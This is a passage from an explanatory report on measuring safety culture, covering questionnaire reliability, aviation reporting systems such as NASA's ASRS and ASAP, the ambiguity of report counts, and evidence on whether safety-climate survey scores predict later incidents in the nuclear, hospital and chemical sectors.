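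Zohar and Luria (2005) found meaningful differences between work groups in the same organisation, which a company-wide average hides. The nuclear survey included questions about work group and contractor status, so an analyst could have compared groups. But with 46 respondents per site, many groups would have been tiny. Operations staff made up about 16% of the sample, or roughly seven people at a typical site.

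Averaging also does not remove errors that everyone at a site shares. If all the staff at one plant gave cautious, favourable answers because they feared their managers, their scores would agree closely and the plant's average would be stable. ICC(2) might even rise, because fear would make that plant's average differ from the others.

### No score marks the line between healthy and unhealthy

The industry average of 5.61 lies between "somewhat agree" and "agree", but Morrow and colleagues write that there are "no established thresholds" for a healthy or unhealthy safety culture, and they do not propose one. Researchers disagree about whether a threshold would make sense, since organisations with quite different cultures may be equally safe.

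To set a threshold from evidence, researchers would need scores from many organisations and enough later accidents to see at what score the risk began to rise. Nuclear accidents are far too rare for that. Less serious events are more common, so researchers can at least test whether plants with lower scores have more of them. ONR's threshold is based only on how plants compare with one another, so some will usually fall below it even if every plant is safe.

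### Aviation's versions

Aviation surveys began by measuring the attitudes of individual crew members. In the 1980s Robert Helmreich, a psychologist at the University of Texas, developed the Cockpit Management Attitudes Questionnaire to survey pilots' views on matters such as whether junior crew members should question the captain and whether stress affects their own performance. Pilots bring these beliefs to the job, and they may differ widely within one airline, whereas a climate survey covers how the airline treats safety. The National Academies cite research in which pilots who saw a genuine commitment to safety at their airline made fewer errors on observed flights.

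Other parts of the industry then developed their own surveys. *Safety Culture Assessment and Continuous Improvement in Aviation* (Key, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a review for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists separate instruments for maintenance crews and airlines, among others. The review found plenty of tools, but many were expensive, poorly validated or of little help in deciding what to change.

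A short survey takes staff less time, but by the alpha formula, a score based on fewer statements is usually less consistent. *Methodological issues and pitfalls of short safety culture questionnaires* describes a deliberately brief survey at a global aviation organisation, with space beside each set of statements for comments, which can explain a low rating.

European air traffic control began working on safety culture after a runway collision in Milan in 2001 and a mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. Until then, many in the industry had thought that good training, equipment and procedures were enough. EUROCONTROL developed a questionnaire with two British universities, tested it with four air traffic providers, and began using it widely in 2005. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, which EUROCONTROL's own staff wrote, 33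 European states have used it, most more than once.

The questionnaire has 48 questions on eight topics, including just culture (the rule that people are not punished for honest mistakes they report), staffing, and colleagues' commitment to safety. For individual questions, EUROCONTROL reports how many people answered favourably, neutrally and unfavourably, which shows splits that an average would hide. People who answer neutrally may not know the answer, may think the question does not apply to them, or may prefer not to say. EUROCONTROL then holds confidential workshops with staff to find out why people answered unfavourably. Senior managers also get a chart with one score per topic, which is quicker to read but hides how the answers were split.

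EUROCONTROL has also compared several companies at one airport on the same chart. This suits airports because airlines, ground handlers and air traffic controllers depend on one another, and a company with a low score on one topic can learn from another that scores higher.

The FAA's 2019 survey was unusual because the regulator was examining itself. The agency did not publish the results, but in leaked excerpts from the survey and the focus groups that followed, staff described an "unwritten code" that favoured a more permissive view of risk. They also said that companies would take a dispute to senior FAA leaders or to Congress if staff got in their way. These pressures might have lowered a score for "management commitment", but nobody could have learned from the score how they worked.

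After the leak, Congress required the FAA to survey its safety staff every year. The National Academies advised the agency to ask how managers handle conflicts between safety and other goals. General questions about whether the agency values safety would be less useful, since few employees of a safety regulator are likely to say no.

### Does a questionnaire measure culture at all?

Guldenmund argues, using Schein's terms, that a safety climate questionnaire collects stated values but cannot reach the assumptions beneath them. Even a well-built survey may therefore show what people say but not why they say it. Guldenmund treats survey results as data that someone still has to interpret.

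The sociologist Susan Silbey, in *Taming Prometheus* (2009), objects to treating culture as a set of attitudes that managers can measure and adjust in individual workers, often those with the least authority. This approach leaves out conflicts of interest and differences in power, such as when a technician and an executive both value safety but only the executive can delay a restart.

Silbey shows how talk of culture can also shift blame. After the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, a spokesman for the American chemical industry pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. Eight months later, a similar accident happened at the company's sister plant in West Virginia. Federal inspectors had found that plant in good order, but after the accident they cited hundreds of longstanding violations.

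Her criticism applies strongly to a single company-wide average, which gives an executive's answer the same weight as a technician's and doesn't show whose view prevails when they disagree. Survey designers can partly address it by reporting results by rank and asking about specific conflicts, such as the one between safety and production in the nuclear survey. Minutes and maintenance records may show who won the last argument about a restart, which a rating scale cannot.

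A survey might still be useful without measuring culture in Guldenmund's sense. If falling scores reliably came before trouble, a regulator could act on them without knowing the assumptions behind them. Morrow and colleagues make a modest claim of this kind, calling a survey one possible indicator but not a full assessment.

The usual reply to both critics is to combine methods, as the National Academies recommend. They suggest using a survey to find departments or topics with unusual scores, holding focus groups to learn what the answers mean, and watching people work at around the same time. Because a survey every two years leaves long gaps, they also suggest that managers check other signs every month or quarter, such as near misses, missed audits and staff concerns.

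Some of these methods answer Guldenmund's objection better than others. He groups interviews and focus groups with questionnaires, as ways of collecting stated values. A focus group can explain a low score, but its members may share their colleagues' blind spots. Observation and documents add more because they show what people did.

Guldenmund proposes a cycle for combining the two kinds of evidence. The researcher forms a theory about a hidden assumption, predicts how it would affect behavior in a particular situation, and checks the prediction. Suppose staff at a plant say that safety comes first, but the plant's list of postponed repairs keeps growing. The researcher might suspect an assumption that the plant can run safely with known defects, and predict that managers will postpone repairs again when the next maintenance shutdown is at risk of running late. If managers extend the shutdown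 and finish the work instead, the theory is probably wrong, and the researcher revises it and tests it again.

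## What do aviation's reporting systems count, and when is a rising count good news?

A survey records what staff think of their organisation in general. Aviation also collects voluntary reports of specific things that went wrong, and American aviation workers and private pilots submit more than 100,000 of them a year. A company can count such reports every month without a questionnaire, which makes the count an attractive measure of reporting culture, or how readily people report errors, near misses and concerns. But the count depends on both how much goes wrong and how much of it people report.

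### Following one report through NASA

The largest American reporting system grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975, then asked NASA to receive the reports because it expected people to share more with an agency that could keep them anonymous. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976.

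In April 2026, a dispatcher, who plans flights from the ground, noticed a fault in the flight-planning program Flightkeys and reported it to NASA. The program was displaying official notices to pilots, about matters such as closed runways, that the dispatcher could not find on the government's own site.

Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), every report has an identification strip with the sender's name and contact details. Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), with the names still attached. An analyst may phone the sender of any other report for more detail. NASA then returns the date-stamped strip as proof of filing and keeps no copy. The analysts delete anything else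 that could identify someone, add the most useful reports to a public database and destroy the originals.

When a report describes a fixable hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. NASA's *Flightkeys Program Anomalies* (2026) is the alert that followed the dispatcher's report. It is dated 20 July, about three months after the problem, and NASA copied it to the FAA, the NTSB, and airline and pilot associations. It does not name the dispatcher's airline or give the day of the event. NASA told the software company that it did not have enough detail to judge whether the report was accurate or how serious the problem was. NASA also cannot make the company respond.

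### What the sender gets in return

The FAA may not use an ASRS report to punish anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. It may still learn of a mistake in some other way, for example because a controller saw an aircraft at the wrong altitude. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot meets four conditions:

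- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of a rule in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days.

NASA (2023) tells pilots that they can use this waiver only once in five years but can report as often as they like.

The waiver probably affects what people report. A pilot who may have broken a rule has a strong reason to file within ten days, especially if a controller noticed. Someone who only saw a confusing runway sign, or a fault in a program, gains nothing personally by reporting it.

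### Airline programmes and compulsory reports

Many airlines also run their own programmes under the FAA's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), a committee of a company manager, an employee representative and an FAA inspector reviews the reports. The members must agree on whether to accept a report and what to do about it, although each only has to find the outcome acceptable. If they cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's representative decides.

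Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee and the company may not use the report for discipline, though the employee may have to complete extra training. Unlike NASA's analysts, the committee works inside the airline, so it can investigate the event and propose a remedy. The company can refuse a proposed change to its procedures, but the programme keeps a record of the refusal and the reason. Once a year, the committee checks whether earlier remedies worked and whether later changes to manuals, checklists or training have undone them. An auditor looking for drift would want to see the records of refusals and of these annual checks.

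Some reports are compulsory. American operators must notify the NTSB of accidents and certain serious incidents, and European rules require pilots, controllers and mechanics to report a longer list of events, normally within 72 hours. These rules give people less choice about whether to report, but the only witness to an event can still say nothing.

Switzerland's Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA) processed 14,972 incident reports in 2025, about 17% more than in 2024. FOCA's *Summary ASR 2025* attributes the rise since 2019 mainly to a better reporting culture, but also to more air traffic and to disrupted GPS signals near conflict zones. Better reporting is good news, more traffic is neutral, and GPS disruption is a hazard. The summary does not estimate how much each contributed, or separate compulsory reports from voluntary ones.

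### Just culture and its blind spot

The protections for people who report follow the thinking of James Reason, a British psychologist whose 1997 account of safety culture has influenced the FAA. As the National Academies summarise it, an organisation that is well informed about its risks has four connected cultures. In a reporting culture, staff feel free, or even obliged, to describe incidents, including their own mistakes. They will do this only in a just culture, where managers do not punish honest mistakes. In a learning culture, the organisation uses the reports to work out what should change, and in a flexible culture, it can make those changes.

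An organisation can have some of these without the others. The FAA's safety office surveyed its own staff in late 2023, and only 37% replied. Officials concluded that employees felt free to speak up, but that the office needed to share lessons better and explain its decisions.

A just culture also needs a rule for what conduct not to excuse. ASAP excludes reckless conduct, which the FAA defines as gross disregard for safety or deliberate indifference to it. It also excludes intentional conduct, meaning an action someone took knowing that a rule prohibited it, with a narrow exception for emergencies.

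The rule on intentional conduct makes ASAP less useful for detecting drift. Suppose the mechanics at one base routinely skip an inspection step they consider pointless. A mechanic who forgets the step once can report it safely, but one who admits to skipping it on purpose may lose protection. The programme therefore encourages reports of slips more than reports of the shared shortcuts that Rasmussen described.

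### How many reports there are

In 2025, NASA expected about 126,000 ASRS reports a year, according to its *Supporting Statement* to the US budget office. Airlines forward about 107,100 of these from their own programmes, and individuals send the other 18,900 directly. In April 2026, NASA received 9,881 reports, about half of them from airline and air taxi pilots (NASA, *Expect the Unexpected*, 2026).

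The number of reports can rise without flying becoming more dangerous. Because airlines forward most of the reports, the total can rise when another company connects its software or a new group of workers joins. *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes how a new programme for air traffic controllers increased the number of reports reaching NASA. The FAA predicted that employees would file more ASAP reports after it stopped taking administrative action over the ones it accepted.

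The long-term figures also suggest that the number of reports is a poor guide to danger. NASA's reporting system received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts in its first three months, according to an early account, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. By April 2026, the monthly number of reports had risen about twentyfold, but monthly alerts had risen by only about a fifth, from an average of 43 to 52. Analysts' limited time may partly explain why alerts rose so little, but many of the extra reports probably describe mistakes that NASA already knew about.

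The choice of starting year also affects whether reporting appears to have risen. NASA's briefing gives 107,879 reports for 2019, 65,656 for 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and 106,087 for 2023, so the 2023 total was slightly lower than the last one before the pandemic. General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) quotes officials who called 2023 "a banner year", with 52% more reports than in 2020. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reported that NASA took the increase as a sign of a healthy safety culture.

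### Five measures

Dividing reports by flights would have removed most of the pandemic's effect. This rate is one of five measures an analyst could take from these systems.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per flight | Reports divided by flights in the same period | It rises if either danger or willingness to report rises |
| Share of staff who report | People who reported at least once, divided by all staff | Some jobs give people more to report |
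| Share of events known only from a report | Reports of events for which no other evidence exists, divided by all reports | It also rises if inspectors and controllers notice less |
| Time to a response | Typical number of days between a report and a reply | Automatic replies shorten it |
| Share of reports that led to a change | Reports that someone acted on, divided by all reports | It falls if people report more problems that are already familiar |

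The people who run a reporting system decide which of these measures are possible. NASA destroys reporters' names, so it cannot calculate what share of an airline's pilots report, but the airline can.

The last two measures describe what the organisation does with a report. They may be better evidence of its culture than the number of reports, especially if ONR is right that a sense of futility deters people from reporting. NASA sent 2,212 alerts from 2006 to 2015 and received 939 responses (Connell, 2016, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*). In 21% of the responses, the recipient had taken action because of the alert, and in another 11% had begun to. But 22% disputed the facts, and 12% said there was too little information to act on, partly because the reports are anonymous. Recipients therefore reported taking or beginning action on about 300 alerts, or 14% of the total. The true share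 may be higher, because some recipients may have fixed the problem without replying.

### Why a doubled count can mean two opposite things

The number of reports equals the number of hazardous events multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose an airline has 100 hazardous events a month and staff report 20% of them, which gives 20 reports. If managers win the staff's trust and the share rises to 40%, the airline will receive 40 reports even though there are no more hazardous events than before. It will also receive 40 if the share stays at 20% but events double to 200.

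A falling count is just as ambiguous and potentially more dangerous. If events double from 100 to 200 in a month while fear or fatigue cuts the share reported from 20% to 5%, the airline's managers will see reports fall from 20 to 10.

What a rising count means also depends on who receives the reports. Staff may send their employer more reports because they trust it, but if nuclear workers take more allegations to the NRC, they may no longer trust their employer.

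### Evidence from English hospitals

Researchers have tested the two readings in English hospitals, which send reports of patient safety incidents to a national database. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) compared reporting rates at all of England's acute hospitals over 18 months. Hospitals with higher rates scored better on staff survey questions about safety culture and incident reporting, and had better risk management ratings. Their death rates, adjusted for the kinds of patients they treated, were apparently no better or worse. Reporting rates also rose steadily after each hospital joined the database, which suggests that staff were getting used to reporting.

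Howell, Burns and colleagues returned to the question in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (2015), when far more reports were available. They analysed 399,751 reports from 2011 and calculated the number per 100 admissions at each of the NHS trusts, which run English hospitals. The table gives some of the correlations between that rate and other data about the trusts.

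| Compared with the reporting rate | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Adjusted death rate | −0.01 |
| Staff say the trust encourages reporting | 0.26 |
| Staff say the trust tells them about incidents | 0.23 |
| Staff hear about changes made after reports | 0.20 |
| Staff say the trust punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 |
| Staff saw an incident in the past month | 0.09 |

The correlation between a trust's reporting rate and the share of its staff who had seen an incident was so weak that it could easily be chance. If reporting rates mainly followed danger, it should have been clearly positive. The rates were more closely related to how trusts treated people who reported, but those correlations were weak too. The strongest, 0.26, accounts for only about 7% of the variation in reporting rates between trusts.

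Across the study's 148 trusts, the correlation between reporting rates and deaths was close to zero. The true figure probably lies between about −0.17 and 0.15, so a strong relation in either direction is unlikely. According to Howell and colleagues, the 2009 study's explanation for finding no relation was low reporting rates, but by 2013 the hospitals were making more than a million reports a year. They advise against using reporting rates to judge how safe a hospital is.

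Death rates are a crude measure of safety, however, because many patients die of their illness no matter how careful the staff are. Hospitals that report more could have fewer injuries or medication errors without having measurably fewer deaths. Both studies also compared different hospitals, so they do not show what a rise or fall in a single hospital's reporting rate means.

### An independent record

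An analyst can tell better reporting from greater danger only with a second record of the same kind of event that does not depend on anyone's decision to report. Airliners carry equipment that records their speed, height and position. Suppose this data shows 50 approaches in a month that were too fast or too high, and crews reported ten of them. If crews later report 20 and the data still shows 50, reporting has improved. If the data shows 100, the number of such approaches has doubled and crews are still reporting one in five.

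The airline has to match the two records before it removes names, dates and flight numbers, so nobody can match them using NASA's public database. The result also applies only to events that the equipment can detect. Crews may be more willing to report a bad approach, which they know the aircraft has recorded, than a mistake that nobody else could discover.

Official counts of the most serious events are harder to influence, but they are small. AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* covers cases in which an aircraft, vehicle or person was wrongly on a runway and a collision was a serious possibility. The FAA counted nine in fiscal 2024, so a 44% rise implies 13 in 2025. If the risk had been the same in both years, chance alone would put 13 or more of the 22 events in the second year about a quarter of the time.

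The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs ASAPs for operators of charter and business aircraft, received 1,072 reports in the first half of 2025 (*ASAP Mid Year Safety Review*, 2025) and 760 in the first half of 2026 (ACSF, 2026), a drop of 29%. Discussing an earlier dip in 2025, ACSF suggested that flying might have become safer or that fewer people might be reporting. AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025) gives lower participation as the more likely explanation, because NASA was still receiving many reports. But most of NASA's reports come through airlines, so its total is weak evidence of how much charter pilots are reporting.

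By the end of the year, ACSF's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* called the decline encouraging, though the foundation planned to check for "Reporting Fatigue". In 2026 the foundation noted that the two most common event types had made up 31–33% of reports for three years running, and inferred that the pattern of risk had not shifted. That may be true, but the shares would also stay the same if pilots had become equally less willing to report every type of event.

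Other ACSF figures give more support to the optimistic reading. Reports of events that the authorities already had evidence of, such as declared emergencies, fell from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to fewer than 30 a quarter. Pilots have the most to gain from reporting these events, so they would probably stop reporting them last. The average number of reports per event also rose, from 1.43 in 2025 to 1.76 in the first half of 2026, whereas one would expect it to fall if individual crew members were losing interest in reporting. However, two pilots who talk after landing may decide together whether to report, and events that neither reports are missing from the figures.

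ACSF acknowledges that its data cannot yet show how much the risk has changed. Comparing ASAP reports with FAA records would be a better test, because FAA staff write up a pilot's deviation from the rules whether or not the pilot has filed an ASAP report. If those write-ups per flight hour had fallen as fast as the same operators' reports, safer flying would be the likelier explanation. If the write-ups had held steady while the reports fell, the operators would have reason to ask why their pilots were reporting less.

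## Do survey scores predict later safety performance?

American nuclear sites with lower survey scores in 2010 tended to perform somewhat worse in 2011. Morrow and colleagues took the 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites and compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010, the year of the survey, and in 2011. Seven of the measures came from the NRC and four from INPO. A higher value on any of these measures means worse performance, so a negative correlation means that sites with higher survey scores performed better.

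| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | **−0.37** | **−0.27** |
| Allegations to the NRC | −0.21 | **−0.36** |
| All findings with a cross-cutting aspect | **−0.39** | −0.20 |
| Findings in human performance | **−0.28** | −0.12 |
| Findings in problem identification and resolution | **−0.37** | **−0.27** |
| Open cross-cutting issues | −0.23 | **−0.26** |
| Level of NRC oversight (Column 1 to 5) | −0.23 | **−0.30** |
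| Chemistry (impurities and corrosion products in plant systems) | **−0.27** | **−0.45** |
| Events caused by human error | **−0.36** | −0.22 |
| Power output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | **−0.31** |
| Injuries to workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The figures in bold are statistically significant, meaning that chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero less than 5% of the time if scores and performance were unrelated. The overall score correlated significantly with six performance measures in 2010 and seven in 2011, but with only three in both years.

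These correlations are modest. In 2011 the score shared about 7% of its variance with shutdowns, 9% with oversight level, 13% with allegations and 20% with chemistry. If the NRC had picked the 13 lowest-scoring sites for extra attention, about four of them would have been among the 13 worst performers the next year, assuming a correlation of −0.30 with later performance and a normal distribution for both. A random selection of 13 sites would include two or three of those worst performers.

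Morrow and colleagues concluded that injuries are less relevant to safety culture than the other measures, since the overall survey score did not correlate significantly with injuries in either year. The 2010 correlation supports this. But the 2011 correlation of −0.25 is almost identical to the −0.26 for cross-cutting issues, which was significant. With 63 sites, the threshold for significance is about −0.25. Two of the survey's nine factors, decision-making and questioning attitude, did correlate significantly with injuries in 2011.

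Only the 2011 figures can test whether the scores predict later performance, because staff answered the survey between mid-June and mid-August 2010, when about half of that year's events had already happened and could have influenced their answers. Even for 2011, the researchers did not check whether the survey added anything to what the NRC already knew. A site with many shutdowns in 2010 may well have had many in 2011 too, and its staff knew about the shutdowns that came before the survey. A tougher test would compare sites with similar 2010 records but different survey scores.

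### How much of this could be chance?

The researchers correlated ten scores (the overall score and nine factors) with 11 performance measures in each of two years, or 220 tests in all. If the scores were unrelated to performance, about 11 of the correlations would have been statistically significant by chance, but nearly 100 were.

The tests overlap heavily, so the results are less decisive than they sound. The factor scores rise and fall together, and several of the measures share data. For example, findings in human performance are a subset of all cross-cutting findings, enough similar findings can lead to a cross-cutting issue, and shutdowns affect the NRC's oversight level. One bad year at a few low-scoring sites could therefore produce many significant results.

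A stricter approach uses only the overall score and divides the 5% significance threshold by the 11 tests for 2011, so a correlation must be stronger than about −0.35 to pass. The correlations with allegations and chemistry still pass. Those with shutdowns and oversight level do not, though they may still be real. For shutdowns, the data are consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.49, which would be quite useful, to −0.02, which would be useless.

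Some of the measures also depend on people's opinions. An inspector who thinks a site is badly run may look harder there and write up more findings, and the staff may have heard the same opinion before they took the survey. Chemistry readings and shutdowns depend much less on opinion, so they are better evidence.

These findings come from a single survey. Morrow and colleagues call them exploratory and write that only repeated surveys could show whether the pattern is stable.

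### Why the joint regressions were weaker

The researchers also tried to predict each measure from all nine factors together. They used multiple regression, which estimates how much each factor matters when the others stay the same. The statistic R² gives the share of variance in the measure that the factors jointly account for. It tends to rise with every factor an analyst adds, even one made of random numbers. Nine random factors and 63 sites would give an R² of about 0.15 on average. Adjusted R² corrects for this, where *n* is the number of sites and *p* the number of factors:

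adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(*n* − 1) / (*n* − *p* − 1)

For shutdowns in 2011, R² was 0.20, and the adjusted figure is 1 − 0.80 × 62/53, or about 0.06.

Only two of the 11 regressions for 2011 were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Adjusted R² was 0.39 for allegations, 0.15 for chemistry, and zero for oversight level, which is about what random factors would achieve. Five regressions were significant for 2010, but those are not predictions.

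The weak regression results are consistent with the simple correlations. A regression with nine factors has nine chances to fit noise, so it needs stronger evidence to reach statistical significance. The factors also overlap so much that 63 sites are too few to separate their effects. For example, hardly any sites were strong on management commitment but weak on decision-making.

Overlap of this kind makes the estimates for individual factors erratic. In the 2011 regression for allegations, a higher score for "prioritising safety" went with more allegations when the other factors were held constant, although the simple correlation between the two was −0.21. A plant manager should not act on this result. The overall score, or one well-chosen factor, is a more reliable guide than nine separate estimates.

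### Which statements predicted best?

"Questioning attitude" correlated most strongly with allegations, at −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011. It also stood out in the 2010 regressions for cross-cutting findings and cross-cutting issues. Decision-making correlated with eight of the measures in 2011, compared with six for questioning attitude, but none of its correlations was as strong.

One likely reason is that people can respond to the survey statements from what they have seen their colleagues do, and truthful answers differ from site to site. A typical statement is "Personnel promptly identify and report conditions that can affect nuclear safety".

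"Personal responsibility" was the weakest predictor, correlating at −0.07 with shutdowns and −0.08 with allegations in 2011. Nearly everyone agreed with its three statements, so the site averages were close together and unreliable. Unreliable scores weaken correlations, roughly in proportion to the square root of their reliability. A true correlation of −0.50 would appear as about −0.27 with this factor's reliability of 0.30, and as about −0.39 with questioning attitude's 0.62. The observed correlations were weaker still, so poor reliability explains only part of the result. How responsible people feel may also have little to do with how their plant runs.

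More allegations went with lower survey scores, whereas hospitals with more incident reports tended to be rated slightly better by their staff. But allegations go outside the company, and Morrow and colleagues also interpreted them as a possible sign that employees had lost confidence in their employer.

This makes the strongest result in the regressions less impressive as a forecast. Staff can express distrust both by giving low scores for questioning attitude and by making allegations to the regulator, so the survey was partly predicting another opinion. The agreement is still useful because going to a regulator takes more effort and courage than answering a survey, which suggests that staff meant their survey answers.

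### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. Three of them appeared between 2006 and 2010, mostly covering injuries and ordinary workplace accidents.

The first, by Clarke (2006), separated studies that counted accidents before the survey from those that counted them afterwards. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) collected 90 studies of factors associated with safe behaviour and accidents. It distinguished an individual worker's view of the safety climate from a view shared by a group. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) made both distinctions.

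| Meta-analysis | What it related | Studies | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | Climate and earlier accidents | 25 | −0.22 |
| Clarke | Climate and later accidents | 6 | −0.33 or −0.35 |
| Christian and colleagues | Shared climate and accidents or injuries, earlier and later together | 6 | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | Shared climate and earlier injuries | 10 | −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues | Shared climate and later injuries | 11 | −0.24 |
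| Beus and colleagues | One worker's view and earlier injuries | 32 | −0.16 |

Beus and colleagues report Clarke's second figure as −0.33, while Morrow and colleagues report it as −0.35. The figures in the table are a little further from zero than a company would see in its own data, because the researchers corrected them for measurement error in the questionnaires.

The highest figure, −0.39, is the least suitable for judging prediction. Only about ten of the 90 studies that Christian and colleagues collected followed people or sites over time. In many of the others, the same workers rated the climate and reported their own accidents in one sitting. Someone who was hurt last month may remember the accident vividly and rate the company harshly, which strengthens the correlation even if survey scores don't predict later accidents. The three meta-analyses found correlations of 0.43 to 0.61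 for safe behaviour, but this problem is probably worst there because staff usually report their own behaviour.

The best estimate of how well scores predict later injuries is therefore the correlation of −0.24 from Beus and colleagues, which uses only injuries that happened after the survey. It agrees well with the nuclear results, but it is an average, and they estimated that the true correlation could range from −0.65 to 0.18 across settings. If those true values follow a bell curve, then in about one setting in eight a better climate would be followed by as many injuries as a worse one, or more.

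Ratings of management's commitment to safety predicted later injuries better than ratings of any other topic. Across ten studies, their correlation with later injuries was −0.30, with a likely range of −0.41 to −0.18. A company with room for only a few questions should probably ask about management's commitment first.

There was much less evidence on serious injuries. Two studies, covering 50 groups in total, counted only later injuries that needed more than first aid. Their average correlation was −0.08, compared with −0.24 on the same basis for the nine studies that included minor injuries. With so few groups, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that surveys are best at predicting the most serious injuries.

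Later writers have been more confident than these figures justify. *How is safety climate formed* (He, 2019), a meta-analysis of what shapes climate, calls climate "a robust predictor of safety outcomes", citing Christian, Beus and their colleagues. Climate predicts injuries on average, but "robust" is too strong a word for a relation that may disappear in some workplaces.

### Do low scores come before injuries, or after them?

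Many researchers had surveyed staff about safety climate, compared the scores with the previous year's injuries, and treated the correlation as evidence that a poor climate leads to injuries. Beus and colleagues pointed out that these studies better fit the opposite explanation, that injuries worsen the climate because people who see a colleague get hurt revise their opinion of how seriously the company takes safety.

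Their results suggest that injuries and safety climate influence each other. Earlier injuries had a correlation of −0.29 with a group's climate score, and the score had a correlation of −0.24 with later injuries, a difference they describe as very small. Earlier injuries correlated more weakly with the views of individual workers (−0.16). One possible reason is that an accident changes the opinion of everyone who hears about it. Another is that most individuals have no injuries, which leaves less variation to explain.

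A third explanation is that dangerous work causes both low scores and injuries. Roofers get hurt more often than accountants and may also rate their workplace as less safe, even if their managers are equally careful. Many questionnaires make this problem worse by asking how risky the job is. Beus and colleagues found such questions in half of the questionnaires that covered more than the company's policies and practices, and concluded that these questions inflate the correlation with injuries.

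Surveying people before the injuries happen does not fully solve the problem. A faulty machine may have caused injuries last year that lowered this year's score, and it may injure someone again next year. The score would then predict injuries without having any effect on them. A regulator might still find the score useful as a warning, but raising it without fixing the machine would not prevent injuries.

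### How soon does a survey go out of date?

*The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (Bergman, Payne and colleagues, 2014) studied one chemical company with 42 sites in 12 countries. In 2007 the company gave its staff a survey that included eight questions on safety climate, and 7,467 responses could be matched to a site. The researchers also collected more than 14,000 incident records from the two years before the survey and the two years after it.

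They divided actual harm into three levels. Minor incidents needed first aid at most or caused less than $10,000 of damage. More serious ones included broken bones and damage of up to $150,000. The worst killed or permanently disabled someone, or caused more than $150,000 of damage.

For each site, the researchers calculated incidents per employee over the first month after the survey, then over the first two months, and so on up to 24. The table shows how much of the variation in these rates between sites the climate score accounted for, after controlling for differences such as region and type of chemical process.

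| Period after the survey | Minor incidents | More serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| First 2 months | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| First 3 months | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| First 4 months | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| First 6 months | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| First 12 months | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| First 24 months | 5.4% | 0.9% |

Bergman and colleagues concluded that the survey predicted the more serious incidents for only three months, while its weaker relation with minor incidents lasted two years. One reason they suggest is that a serious incident prompts the company to act, so the site soon differs from what staff had described. They recommend surveying at least every quarter. Bergman and Payne (2018), in *Interdisciplinary collaborations facilitate safety climate research*, later recommended only that companies survey more than once a year.

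The three-month limit is uncertain. With only 42 sites, the researchers did not test for statistical significance and treated anything above 1% as worth interpreting. By a rough calculation, a survey unrelated to incidents would still account for about 2% on average by chance. The 10.8% in the first month stands out from that, but the data do not clearly show when the relation disappears. The researchers acknowledge that they may be reading too much into small fluctuations. Safety+Health's *Safety assessments should be conducted at least every 3 months, study says* omits that caution and quotes Bergman as saying that a survey has "basically no predictive power" from four months out.

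Other evidence also suggests that surveys lose predictive value with time. Across the 11 studies that Beus and colleagues pooled, the correlation with later injuries was weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. Three of the four researchers who pooled the studies also worked on the chemical company study, so independent replication would be useful. The nuclear results point the other way, since the overall score still correlated with seven of the 11 measures even though the 2011 events began more than four months after the survey closed. This may be because water chemistry and oversight level change more slowly than injury rates.

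At this company, past incident rates predicted later rates much better than the climate score did. A site's rate of minor incidents in the year before the survey correlated at 0.90 with its rate in the year after, and the correlation for more serious incidents was 0.71. The climate score's correlations with the following year's rates were only −0.21 for minor incidents and 0.08 for more serious ones. The company could have used the previous year's incident counts, without the survey, to predict which sites would have the most incidents. A survey is more valuable where no such records exist or where past incidents no longer predict future ones well.

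The past is a poor guide when an organisation drifts, but none of these results shows that a survey can detect drift, because they all compare sites with one another. Bergman and colleagues had only one survey, and they leave open whether a change in score would predict incidents better than the score itself. They also expect survey results to go out of date sooner in organisations where more happens each month. That probably includes an AI developer that releases several models a year and hires quickly, so an annual survey there could be out of date for most of the year.

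### How close does the evidence come to major accidents?

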